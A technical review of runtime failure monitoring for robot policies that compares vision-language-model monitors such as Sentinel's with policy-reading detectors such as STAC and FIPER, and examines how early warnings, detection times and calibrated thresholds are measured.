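# Vision-language models as external monitors of robot behaviour, and why they struggle to predict failures before they occur

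## How a robot's failures are monitored, and what counts as predicting one

Runtime failure monitoring means watching a robot while it works and raising an alarm when the task is going wrong. It matters more as robots move from assembly lines, where engineers arrange everything around a fixed motion, to homes, offices and shops. Robots there increasingly run on programs learned from data, which fail in ways nobody can list beforehand. An alarm gives the robot or its operator a chance to stop, try another way or ask for help.

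Several research groups monitor robots with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A VLM can assess from the robot's camera images whether a task is on track, often without any training on that task. Other researchers object that such a monitor can detect an error only once it is visible. Both sides use the word "early", but they often measure it in ways that can't be compared.

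### Learned policies and where a monitor can stand

A policy is the program that turns what a robot observes (camera images, the positions of its joints) into actions. The policies discussed here come mostly from imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task many times and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, credits large-scale learning of this kind with the most compelling recent results in robot manipulation. A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that errors compound. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes its next action a little worse and takes it further from what it was trained on. Researchers call situations unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD).

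A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a VLM. It takes images and an instruction such as "put the plate in the cabinet" and outputs robot actions. VLAs handle many tasks with one network, but they still fail often. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran three VLAs for 500 rollouts each on LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long tasks. A rollout is one attempt at a task, ending at success or the time limit. π0 succeeded in 81.4 per cent of its rollouts, π0-FAST in 61.4 per cent and OpenVLA in 53.8 per cent.

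Many policies plan a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and carry out only the first few before taking a new observation. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, π0 planned 50 actions at a time and executed five, while OpenVLA produced a single action at each step. Chunks let a monitor examine planned actions before the robot takes them. Successive chunks also overlap, so a monitor can compare the policy's earlier and current plans for the same moment. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to detect failures, because a policy that keeps revising its plan for the same moment is probably failing.

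That detector is a policy-reading monitor, which uses the policy's encoded inputs, its internal states or the distribution of actions it might take. An external monitor observes only the robot and its scene. Agia and colleagues ran one of each in parallel. Their external monitor was a VLM that received the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and answered either "ok" or "failure".

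Ma and colleagues call detectors that work from camera images after the fact "reactive", and those that use information available before the next action "proactive". These names imply that a monitor's inputs determine when it raises an alarm, but that timing has to be measured. Ma and colleagues themselves class VLMs that predict failures before execution as proactive, although they also work from images.

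### One failed grasp, second by second

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts dishes into a cabinet, where a slightly bad grasp can end in a dropped dish. Suppose the robot has 60 seconds to put away one plate. The times below are invented, but the order of events is ordinary.

| Time | Moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
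| 10 s | First deviation | The gripper comes down a centimetre to one side |
| 12 s | Failure onset | The fingers close on the rim with too little grip |
| 15 s | Visible error | The plate tilts as the arm rises |
| 17 s | Last chance of recovery | The arm is still low enough to set the plate down |
| 18 s | Loss | The plate falls |
| 60 s | Time limit | The arm is still going through the motions, empty |

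Failure onset is the moment when the error that ruins the rollout begins. An alarm at 11 seconds comes before onset, so it predicts the failure. An alarm at 16 seconds detects a failure already under way, with one second left to save the plate, and an alarm at 20 seconds comes after the plate has broken. As fractions of the time limit, the three alarms are at 0.18, 0.27 and 0.33. All three would count as early in a paper that measures time against the end of the rollout.

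How much a late alarm matters depends on the task. In a block-sorting task from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), the policy cannot reach a block that falls off the table outside its box, and the researchers ended the rollout there. An alarm after the fall comes too late for the robot to recover. Ma and colleagues observed that π0, by contrast, often fails by repeatedly trying and failing to grasp an object. If each miss leaves the object where it was, the robot can still recover until time runs short, and a monitor that needs two or three misses to detect the failure delays the robot by a few seconds.

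Onset is harder to pin down than the table suggests. Ma and colleagues went through their rollouts frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from the task and, if it recovered, when it did so. *ProTracer* (2026), which diagnoses failures after the event, uses the earliest deviation from which the robot never recovers, so a failed grasp followed by a good one does not count. That rule is sensible for someone with the whole recording, but a monitor cannot apply it while the robot is working, because that would require knowing whether the next attempt will succeed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a more mechanical rule, placing onset at the last drop of the object or at the step by which a fixed share of successful rollouts had reached the stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever comes first. For the plate,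 these rules could put onset anywhere from about 10 to 15 seconds, and the lead time of the same alarm (the time between a warning and the event it warns of) would shift accordingly.

The terms "detection" and "prediction" are also used inconsistently. Strictly, failure detection means reporting that a rollout is failing at any time before it ends, and failure prediction means reporting a coming failure before the error has happened. Agia and colleagues try to judge whether the policy will fail if it continues to the time limit, and they call this detection. Römer and colleagues pose almost the same problem and call it prediction. In both cases the monitor forecasts the outcome at the time limit. By that standard, if a robot breaks a plate forty seconds before the limit, an alarm raised just afterwards counts as a correct forecast, even though the error has already happened.

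Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared the timing of alarms with the onset of failure. They had a VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, mark the approximate onset in failed LIBERO-10 rollouts, first from frames 25 timesteps apart and then from more closely spaced frames around its first estimate. They tested nine monitors on π0, none of them an external VLM. On average, six raised their alarms after the onset. One of these was SAFE-MLP, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal states as input. Calculating from the published averages puts its alarms about 26 per cent of the way through the failed rollouts it detected, which was still 2 per cent of a rollout after the onset. That gap is only about ten timesteps and a model labelled the onsets, so it is weak evidence that the alarms came after the onset. The gap for ACCEL, which computes its score from the policy's action generation, was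 12 per cent.

A positive lead time can also be misleading. Diff-DAgger, another monitor of action uncertainty, had the longest average lead of the nine monitors on π0, at 12 per cent of the rollout, and caught nearly all of the 60 failures. But the accuracy figures in the same comparison imply that it also raised the alarm on about 93 per cent of the successful rollouts. A monitor that raises the alarm on almost every rollout can do so before a failure begins without having predicted it, so lead time must be judged together with the false-alarm rate.

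Some researchers score an alarm by when it occurs relative to the start of the failure, but they disagree on which timing should count. *PREFAIL* (2026), which covers robots that pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, scores a warning after the true stop time as a false positive. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the score passes the threshold at or after the annotated onset. A brief alarm that ends just before the failure begins would be a success under the first rule and a miss under the second.

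### How papers score a monitor

In most evaluations, researchers run the policy many times, label each rollout a failure or a success, and check which ones the monitor flagged. A rollout counts as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any timestep. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successes that it does not flag, so the false alarm rate is 1 − TNR.

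$$\text{TPR}=\frac{\text{failures flagged}}{N_{\text{fail}}}\qquad \text{TNR}=\frac{\text{successes not flagged}}{N_{\text{succ}}}$$

$$\text{Balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR})$$

Balanced accuracy matters because successes and failures rarely come in equal numbers. If a policy succeeds 81 per cent of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 81 per cent of rollouts correctly, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

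Detection time is the moment of the first alarm, $t_i$, as a fraction of the rollout's length or time limit $T$:

$$\text{DT}_i=\frac{t_i}{T}$$

Neither accuracy nor detection time is enough alone, because a monitor can reach a high accuracy by waiting until the last timestep and a perfect detection time by flagging everything at the first. Römer and colleagues therefore proposed timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which Liu and colleagues call bTWA. It is balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure counts as $1-t_i/T$ instead of 1.

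$$\text{TWA}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flagged failures}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T}\right)+\text{TNR}\right)$$

The reasoning is that a monitor raising the alarm at time $t_i$ predicts the outcome correctly only from then on, which is a fraction $1-t_i/T$ of the timesteps.

Suppose two monitors each watch the same 100 failed and 100 successful rollouts. Monitor A flags 95 of the failures, all of them 90% of the way through the rollout, and raises five false alarms. Monitor B flags 80 failures, all of them 30% of the way through, and raises 20 false alarms. A's balanced accuracy is ½ (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95 and B's is 0.80. TWA gives more credit for earlier flags, so each failure caught counts as 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. A's TWA is therefore ½ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.52, and B ranks higher with ½ (0.80 × 0.7 + 0.80) = 0.68.

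| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | TWA | Detection time, detected failures only | Detection time, misses counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 95 failures at 0.9, 5 false alarms | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| B: 80 failures at 0.3, 20 false alarms | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Silent throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 1.00 |
| Alarm at the first step, always | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stopwatch that rings at 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

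A monitor that never raises an alarm and one that always raises it at the first step both score 0.5 on both measures, so 0.5 is the baseline for judging a published TWA. Monitor A's TWA is barely above that, despite its 95 per cent accuracy. A is excellent for sorting good attempts from bad ones afterwards, but useless for saving the plate.

The stopwatch in the last row has no camera and no access to the policy. It works if every successful rollout ends by 0.8 of the time limit, because only failures are still running at that point. Failed rollouts tend to last until the limit, and Römer and colleagues found that monitors which add up their scores from the start of a rollout recognise failures mainly by how long they last. In one of their tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape, they set the time limit by the longest successful rollout, which removes the stopwatch's advantage.

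The two right-hand columns show a difference in how detection time is averaged. Römer and colleagues average over detected failures only, while Liu and colleagues also include missed failures, counting each as 1. A monitor that flags ten failures out of 100, each at 0.1 of the rollout, has a detection time of 0.10 under the first convention and 0.91 under the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the first convention, enters 1 only if the monitor flags no failures, and warns that a detector with very few alarms can have a low detection time without being useful. To guard against this, Römer and colleagues put detection times in brackets wherever TPR or TNR is below 0.4.

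Papers also differ in what they divide the alarm time by. Liu and colleagues use the length of the rollout being monitored, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* uses the length of the task's longest rollout. If a rollout ends at half that longest length because a block has fallen off the table, an alarm just before the fall gets a value near 1 by the first method and near 0.5 by the second.

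All of these scores give failures and successes equal weight, but a working robot fails less often than it succeeds. If one rollout in 20 fails, then in 2,000 rollouts monitor A would raise 95 justified alarms and 95 false ones. Monitor B, despite its better TWA, would raise 80 justified alarms and 380 false ones, so more than four in five of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

Some papers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. It needs no alarm threshold, but it doesn't show when the score rose if it is computed on whole rollouts. Ma and colleagues also compute it on single timesteps, against their hand-marked onsets and recoveries, which tests whether the score rises at the right time. This version counts a temporary error as an error while it lasts, even if the rollout ends in success.

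### Setting the threshold on successful rollouts

Most monitors compute a number from their inputs at every timestep and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Researchers commonly set that threshold from successful rollouts alone, because failures are dangerous to collect on a real robot and no collection would cover all the ways a task can go wrong. They usually do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that provides a guarantee from a small sample with few assumptions.

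1. Collect $M$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Note the highest score that each of them reached at any timestep.
3. Choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, $\delta$, for instance 0.05.
4. Put the $M$ highest scores in ascending order and take the one at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ as the threshold.

If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the first $M$, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $M+1$, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$. With 19 rollouts and $\delta=0.05$, the values used in the surgical-robot evaluation, the threshold's position is 19, which makes it the highest score seen in any success. Fewer rollouts give a looser bound. With ten, the number Römer and colleagues had for each of their two real-robot tasks, the strictest possible bound is one false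 alarm in eleven successful rollouts.

The guarantee covers the whole rollout because step 2 takes the highest score over all timesteps. A band that follows the usual course of the scores over time can keep this guarantee, but a separate threshold for each timestep loses it, because a successful rollout then has many chances to cross one. Liu and colleagues tried both on OpenVLA with the part of their monitor that uses only camera images. Separate thresholds lowered the mean detection time from 0.450 to 0.147, but also lowered balanced accuracy from 0.744 to 0.618. Much of an apparent gain in early warning can therefore come from the choice of threshold, without any change in the monitor's scores.

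*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the bound does not hold outside the conditions of the calibration rollouts. Römer and colleagues' results give an idea of the size of the effect. They set $\delta$ between 0.01 and 0.10, but their combined monitor still flagged 16 per cent of successful rollouts with a guaranteed threshold. Many of their test rollouts were OOD by design, and they had also reused the training rollouts for calibration, which strictly violates the theorem's conditions. The monitor flagged 35 per cent of successful rollouts with the threshold that gave their best TWA, a step-by-step threshold with no guarantee.

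The method gives no guarantee about missed failures, even under ideal conditions, because its calibration uses no failed rollouts and so does not depend on how high failures score. For example, a monitor that ignored the robot and gave each rollout a single random number as its score would, once calibrated this way, still keep false alarms at or below $\delta$, but it would catch failures at the same negligible rate. Bounding the rate of missed failures would require a sample of failures that resembles future ones, and Römer and colleagues say they do not assume one.

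A VLM that answers only "ok" or "failure" produces no score to calibrate. The VLM monitor in the surgical-robot evaluation, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, worked from one video frame per second and answered in this way, so it was not subject to the 5 per cent limit applied to the detectors with continuous scores.

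## The case for a vision-language model that watches from outside

Even a VLM that answers only "ok" or "failure" can compare the robot's behaviour with its instruction. Supporters of VLM monitors consider this comparison essential because a policy can be consistent and confident but wrong. Suppose the robot in the plate example carries the plate smoothly to a drawer beside the cabinet and leaves it there. Each new plan agrees with the previous one, and the scene looks much like the training data. A monitor that checks the policy's statistics would detect nothing unusual, even though anyone who knew the instruction would see that the plate is in the wrong place.

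In presenting Sentinel, their pair of monitors, Agia and colleagues describe policies that stall, drift away from the task or put an object down in the wrong place, all without wavering between plans. They argue that to catch these failures, a monitor has to watch the robot for a while and know what the robot is supposed to achieve.

An external VLM also needs no recordings of failures and no training on the task. It takes only camera images and text, so an operator can replace the policy without changing the monitor, or monitor a policy whose developer keeps the network private. It can also produce a written explanation of its verdict, whereas a score above a threshold indicates only that something is unusual.

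Some of the VLM's information about the task comes from the person who writes the prompt. For a task in which two robot arms close a box, Agia and colleagues specified that the arms should push up both side lids at the same time and then together fold the back lid, without gripping any of the lids. They included this detail to make clear how the robot should behave and what counts as finished.

### Erratic failures and task-progression failures

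Sentinel divides failures into two categories. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plans, and the robot may hit something, knock an object over or end up in a state that is hard to reset. In a task-progression failure, the plans stay consistent but the robot is not getting the task done. A detector called STAC uses the policy's action distribution to detect erratic failures, and a VLM detects task-progression failures. The robot stops if either raises an alarm.

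Agia and colleagues define task-progression failures as all failures that are not erratic, so every failure falls into one of the two categories and they can choose a detector for each. They raise an alarm when either detector does, rather than combining the two with weights, because tuning weights would require examples of failures and because the detectors run at different speeds. However, this rule means that false alarms add up. If STAC flags 5 per cent of successful rollouts and the VLM flags 10 per cent, the pair can flag as many as 15 per cent.

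### How STAC measures erratic behaviour

STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) relies on the overlap between successive action chunks. If the policy plans $h$ actions and carries out $k$ of them before planning again, the overlap is $h-k$ actions long. In three of the four tasks, $h$ was 16 and $k$ was 4, so the overlap was 12 actions.

Comparing one old plan with one new plan would not work. A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample a left-hand plan first and a right-hand plan next, purely by chance. STAC therefore samples a batch of 32 or 256 plans at each planning step and measures how far the whole distribution has moved. The distances accumulate over the rollout:

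$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\left(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right),\qquad t=jk$$

Here $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions as the policy planned them at timestep $ik$, and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ is the distribution for the same moments when it planned again $k$ steps later. For the distance $\hat D$, Agia and colleagues tried several standard measures. The one they used in most of the combined tests is the maximum mean discrepancy:

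$$\hat D=\mathbb E[\kappa(a,a')]+\mathbb E[\kappa(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb E[\kappa(a,b)],\qquad \kappa(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

The plans $a$ and $a'$ come from the old batch, and $b$ and $b'$ come from the new one. The similarity $\kappa$ is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls with the distance between two plans. If both batches have the same mix of left-hand and right-hand plans, the terms cancel and the distance between the batches is zero. If every old plan goes left and every new plan goes right, the last term vanishes and the distance between the batches approaches 2.

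STAC assumes that a policy in familiar conditions in effect predicts the situation it will be in a few steps later, so its next plan matches its last. In unfamiliar conditions, the situation turns out differently and the plan changes. Adding up the distances between successive plans lets STAC detect a robot that jitters slightly throughout, even if no single step stands out.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts, with 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. The distances are never negative, so each rollout's total is highest at the end. Agia and colleagues can therefore calibrate on final totals alone and bound false alarms over the whole rollout, under the conditions described earlier for conformal prediction. The drawback is that a running total partly measures how long the rollout has lasted.

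The choice of calibration rollouts also matters. Agia and colleagues removed successes in which the robot jittered or behaved unacceptably, because leaving them in would have made STAC less sensitive. They also tried calibrating on the policy's own training demonstrations to avoid collecting rollouts, but false alarms rose significantly.

### The question put to the VLM

The VLM receives the video so far as a series of images, about one per second. Besides stating the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, the prompt has the VLM work through four steps:

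1. Write questions whose answers would describe the full motion of the robot and the relevant objects.
2. Answer them in fine visual detail.
3. Judge from the answers and the elapsed time whether the robot is making progress.
4. Conclude with "ok" or "failure".

Agia and colleagues found that the VLM described the video more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when they supplied them.

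The monitor is given the elapsed time and the time limit because a slow robot halfway through a task can look the same in the images as a robot that is stuck. If the robot has closed one lid of a box after 8 of its 24 seconds, it is on schedule, but if only one lid is closed after 23 seconds, it will almost certainly fail.

The prompt also tells the VLM not to report failure unless the robot is unlikely to finish in the time left. The stated reason is that the video shows only the progress so far and the robot moves slowly. Caution also limits false alarms from Sentinel, the combined system, since every false alarm from the VLM becomes one from Sentinel. But the instruction discourages early warnings. If the robot has a weak grip on a plate and plenty of time left, a VLM that follows the prompt would probably answer "ok".

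A single prompt was not reliable enough for a task in which the robots cover an object with a cloth. Agia and colleagues added a second prompt with a video of a successful rollout and a third with pictures of the finished scene, then took the majority verdict of the three. The added video and pictures show only successes, so the VLM still needed no examples of failure.

### What the experiments found

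The policies were diffusion policies, which produce actions by refining random noise step by step. Agia and colleagues tested the pair on three tasks. In Close Box, two simulated mobile arms fold down three lids within 24 seconds. In Cover Object, they lay a cloth over a box within 13 seconds. In Push Chair, a real one-armed robot pushes a chair under a table. The researchers created OOD conditions by resizing the box in Close Box, and by moving the box in Cover Object and the chair in Push Chair.

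The VLMs were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were leading models in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The true positive and true negative rates below combine in-distribution and out-of-distribution rollouts. Detection times are in seconds, averaged over detected failures.

| Test | Monitor | TPR | TNR | Detection time, in-distribution / OOD |
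|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic failures | STAC | 0.99 | 0.94 | 7.2 / 14.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.91 | 21.2 / 21.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.55 | 17.2 / 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.35 | 23.2 / 23.2 |
| | STAC + GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.87 | 5.5 / 14.3 |
| Close Box, task-progression failures | STAC | 0.65 | 0.97 | 5.5 / 9.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.89 | 21.2 / 22.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.57 | 17.2 / 15.5 |
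| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 23.2 / 23.2 |
| | STAC + GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.86 | 5.5 / 12.2 |
| Cover Object, task-progression failures | STAC | 0.12 | 0.93 | 2.4 / 7.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.6 / 10.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.6 / 7.5 |
| | Claude, one prompt | 0.79 | 0.84 | 12.0 / 12.0 |
| | Claude, three prompts | 0.85 | 0.93 | 12.0 / 12.0 |
| | STAC + Claude, three prompts | 0.88 | 0.89 | 2.4 / 8.7 |
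| Push Chair, real robot | STAC | 0.80 | 0.90 | 9.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.90 | 1.00 | 12.9 |
| | STAC + GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.90 | 9.6 |

The Cover Object task gives the clearest support for the argument based on confident but wrong behaviour. The policy tends to let go of the cloth, without hesitation, before reaching the box. STAC flagged 12 per cent of the failures and 7 per cent of the successes, so it could hardly tell them apart. Claude with three prompts caught 85 per cent of the failures with the same 7 per cent false alarm rate.

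A second result favours the VLM over monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes. In the erratic Close Box test, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of the OOD rollouts. Three detectors that compared the robot's visual input with that of earlier successes flagged all of these successful rollouts, because the resized box looked unusual. GPT-4o flagged only 5 per cent of them. The task-progression tests don't allow this comparison, because the policy almost always succeeded in familiar conditions and almost always failed in OOD ones. A detector of unfamiliar scenes could also have scored well there.

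The VLMs needed video to do this. Given only the latest image, none of the three recognised more than 7 per cent of the Close Box successes, because a single image could not show that the lids had started open and that the robot had closed them. In one false alarm, the model classified the attempt as a failure because the time was up and it detected no sign of folded lids. Without other evidence, it relied on the elapsed time, much like the stopwatch monitor described earlier.

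In that example, the model gave a fluent explanation for a wrong conclusion. Even with video, Claude and Gemini often mistook closed lids for open ones or failed to notice that the robot had made progress. An explanation helps an operator who can check it against the images, but it does not make the model's verdict more likely to be right.

### What the two detectors add to each other

Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detects over 97 per cent of failures, 18 per cent more than either detector alone. They also report that, for task-progression failures in simulation, adding the VLM to STAC raised the share detected from 44 to 93 per cent but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 per cent.

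These figures average over different results. Sentinel caught every erratic failure and every Push Chair failure, but 88 per cent of those in Cover Object. The first figure may come from a plain average of 100, 93 and 100 per cent, which is 97.7. Across the four tests, Sentinel's two detectors together had a true positive rate 1, 8, 3 and 10 points higher than the better detector alone, below 18 points in every case. The 10-point gain in Push Chair amounts to a single rollout, since the test had only ten failures.

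False alarms offset much of these gains. On erratic failures in Close Box, adding GPT-4o to STAC raised the false alarm rate from 6 to 13 per cent and caught one more failure in every hundred. By balanced accuracy, calculated from the table, the combination outperformed the better of the two detectors only on task-progression failures in Close Box, with 0.91 against 0.89. In the other three tests, it matched the better detector or scored slightly lower.

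Combining STAC and GPT-4o is useful even if the pair doesn't outperform the better of the two, because an operator doesn't know beforehand which kind of failure is coming. STAC alone would have missed 88 per cent of the failures in Cover Object, and GPT-4o alone would have missed 23 per cent of the erratic ones in Close Box. The pair's true positive rate never fell below 0.88.

A more serious problem is choosing the VLM. GPT-4o was the most reliable on Close Box, but on Cover Object it flagged 95 per cent of the successes as failures. Claude did well on Cover Object but poorly on Close Box. Sentinel's results use GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude for Cover Object. Somebody setting up the monitor for a new task would not have this comparison, and to choose well they would need labelled failures, which the method is supposed to do without. Agia and colleagues expected better models to remove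 these differences. They also suggested that GPT-4o did better on Push Chair because real images are more familiar to VLMs than simulated ones, though 20 rollouts are too few to settle that.

### When the VLM raised its alarms

The detection times need careful interpretation because Agia and colleagues queried the VLM only twice per rollout. In simulation, the second query came at the policy's last planning step, 23.2 seconds into Close Box and 12.0 seconds into Cover Object, so the VLM was judging a nearly finished attempt.

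Most of the useful alarms came at the end of the run. On Cover Object, Claude with three prompts raised its alarms at an average of 12.0 seconds, so all of them came at the second query rather than the first, which was at 5.6 seconds. GPT-4o averaged 22.0 seconds on the out-of-distribution Close Box failures, so most of its alarms also came at the end. Gemini often raised the alarm earlier, but it also flagged 43 per cent of the Close Box successes in the task-progression test.

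These alarms have little value as early warnings when scored by the timestep-wise accuracy introduced earlier. Calculated from the published averages, that accuracy is about 0.49 for Claude with three prompts on Cover Object and about 0.48 for GPT-4o on the task-progression failures in Close Box. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.50. Even on those Close Box failures, which the VLM is meant to catch, STAC alone scores about 0.70 and STAC with the VLM about 0.68, because the VLM's late detections add less accuracy than its false alarms remove.

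These results don't rule out that a VLM could have warned sooner. It was queried only twice, which gave it one chance before the end, and the prompt discouraged it from warning. The data also don't show how many of the errors had already happened at the first query, because Agia and colleagues labelled whole rollouts as successes or failures without marking the onset. They chose this so that they wouldn't have to define failure separately for each task. The experiment therefore measures how well a VLM recognises a failed attempt near its end.

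One of the published times also looks wrong. In the OOD rollouts of Cover Object, STAC caught 9 per cent of the failures, at 7.7 seconds on average, and Claude raised all its alarms at 12.0 seconds. If the two combined stop at the first alarm, they should average about 11.6 seconds, but the table gives 8.7.

### Which failures can wait

This is consistent with the design of Sentinel, the best-known system of this kind. Agia and colleagues assign its VLM only failures that, in their view, do not need immediate intervention, and they leave the urgent ones to STAC. They accept GPT-4o's average response time of 14 seconds for the same reason. They also list as a limitation that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

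For many failures this is reasonable. A robot that stalls in front of a cabinet wastes time but breaks nothing. An alarm near the time limit still keeps the robot from starting the next job before the last one is finished, such as closing the cabinet door on a plate that is sticking out.

But the experiments did not test the assumption that failures STAC cannot detect leave enough time for a slower detector, and this assumption fits poorly with how the categories are defined. A failure counts as task progression if the policy's plans stay consistent, regardless of how fast the damage happens. In the plate example, the policy may close the gripper a centimetre off and lift, repeating the same plan until the plate falls six seconds after the bad grasp. That is a task-progression failure, so it goes to the slow detector, although only a fast one could save the plate.

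A faster VLM, queried more often, would remove the delay caused by the schedule and the response time, but it would not help if the poor grip is invisible until the plate tilts. The argument from confident but wrong behaviour doesn't address that case, because it establishes only that someone who knows the task can see mistakes that the policy's statistics miss, not when those mistakes become visible.

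### Later accounts and newer models

In his March 2026 thesis, Agia describes the failures Sentinel detects as "imminent" and credits the combination with earlier and more reliable intervention. The evidence is unchanged from 2024, with the same VLMs and figures, and he repeats that Sentinel does not aim to predict failures. His wider plan has changed, however. He now expects large, slow models to monitor for failures and correct them within the robot's own control system, alongside a fast policy. To anticipate failures, he looks to world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Because these take a lot of computation, he suggests running them only when the policy is uncertain.

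*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested STAC and an external VLM on the same rollouts of π0.5, a newer VLA policy. The VLM was Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model trained on videos of successful and failed robot attempts to estimate how far a task has progressed. Because its output is a number, its threshold can be calibrated. The researchers recorded how the estimate usually rises in successful attempts and raised an alarm when the current attempt fell too far behind that pattern.

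Across 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures, STAC had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Robometer reached 0.779 without training on these tasks, and 0.922 after fine-tuning on successes and failures from them. On a real robot, where the researchers judged each timestep instead of whole rollouts, STAC scored 0.45, Robometer 0.70 and the fine-tuned version 0.75.

This supports, somewhat indirectly, the claim that consistency is not enough. An AUROC near 0.5 means that STAC's scores were no higher for failures than for successes. π0.5 may have failed with steady plans, as we would expect if the claim is true, or it may have often changed its plans and still succeeded. Either way, a monitor that watched the scene separated failures from successes better than one that checked whether the plans agreed.

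The results give less support to the idea that a VLM needs no failures to learn from. Robometer's original training included failed attempts, and it performed best after fine-tuning on more of them from the tasks being monitored. Before this fine-tuning, with the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught 8 per cent of the failures by the halfway point of the rollout and 33 per cent by the end. Fine-tuning raised these shares to 34 and 72 per cent, and moved the average alarm from 67 to 56 per cent of the way through the rollout. These alarms are earlier than most of those from Sentinel's VLMs, but their timing as a fraction of the rollout doesn't show whether the error had already happened.

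Robometer is also a different kind of monitor from the one Agia and colleagues proposed. It estimates progress without writing out its reasoning, so its results provide little evidence of how a current general-purpose VLM would do with Sentinel's prompt. Liu and colleagues also chose Robometer as the vision-based monitor to compare with their own, partly because it responds relatively quickly, and they too fine-tuned it on their own rollouts.

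Neither half of Sentinel is well suited to one of the real-robot tasks, pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that spills could occur by chance even when the robot's actions resembled those in training, and that they took up only a small part of the image. STAC scored 0.34 on this task, Robometer 0.66 and the fine-tuned version 0.53. A spill doesn't require erratic behaviour, and it can happen before a slow monitor responds. If STAC is as weak on other VLAs as it was on π0.5, Sentinel would have to rely on its VLM for urgent failures as well, a role its designers deliberately avoided giving it.

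## The case that early warning signs lie inside the policy

Most of the useful alarms from Sentinel's VLM came near the end of a rollout. Römer and colleagues, who developed the policy-reading monitor FIPER, argue in their paper's appendix that VLM monitors are "inherently unsuitable for predicting failures early before they occur" because these monitors lack information about the distribution of the policy's inputs and outputs. If this is right, a more capable VLM would not solve the problem, because it would still lack that information.

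They also call VLM monitors inherently slow, but that is a separate objection, which a smaller model or faster hardware could answer.

Park and colleagues are more cautious, writing that VLM methods tend to detect failures only after they have fully manifested. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, write that because a VLA combines perception and control in one network, an operator may have little outward evidence that the policy can no longer cope. By the time the robot's movements look wrong, it may be too late to save the rollout.

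### The argument step by step

None of these papers sets out the argument in full. Assembled from Römer and colleagues' remarks, with one missing step supplied, it goes like this:

1. What the robot does next depends on the actions that the policy is about to produce.
2. Before a failure, the policy receives inputs unlike its training data, and its actions become uncertain.
3. An external VLM has no information about either of these signs.
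4. Until the error is visible, nothing else in the scene shows that a failure is coming.
5. An external VLM can therefore raise a justified alarm only once the error is visible.

Römer and colleagues write that the policy's actions determine what happens next, but they use the point to criticise monitors that read only the policy's inputs. FIPER is based on the hypothesis that failures are linked to the two warning signs, which their experiments test. The claim that the VLM lacks information comes from the appendix. The conclusion that early warning signs lie inside the policy also requires that the scene offer no other early evidence, which they never claim.

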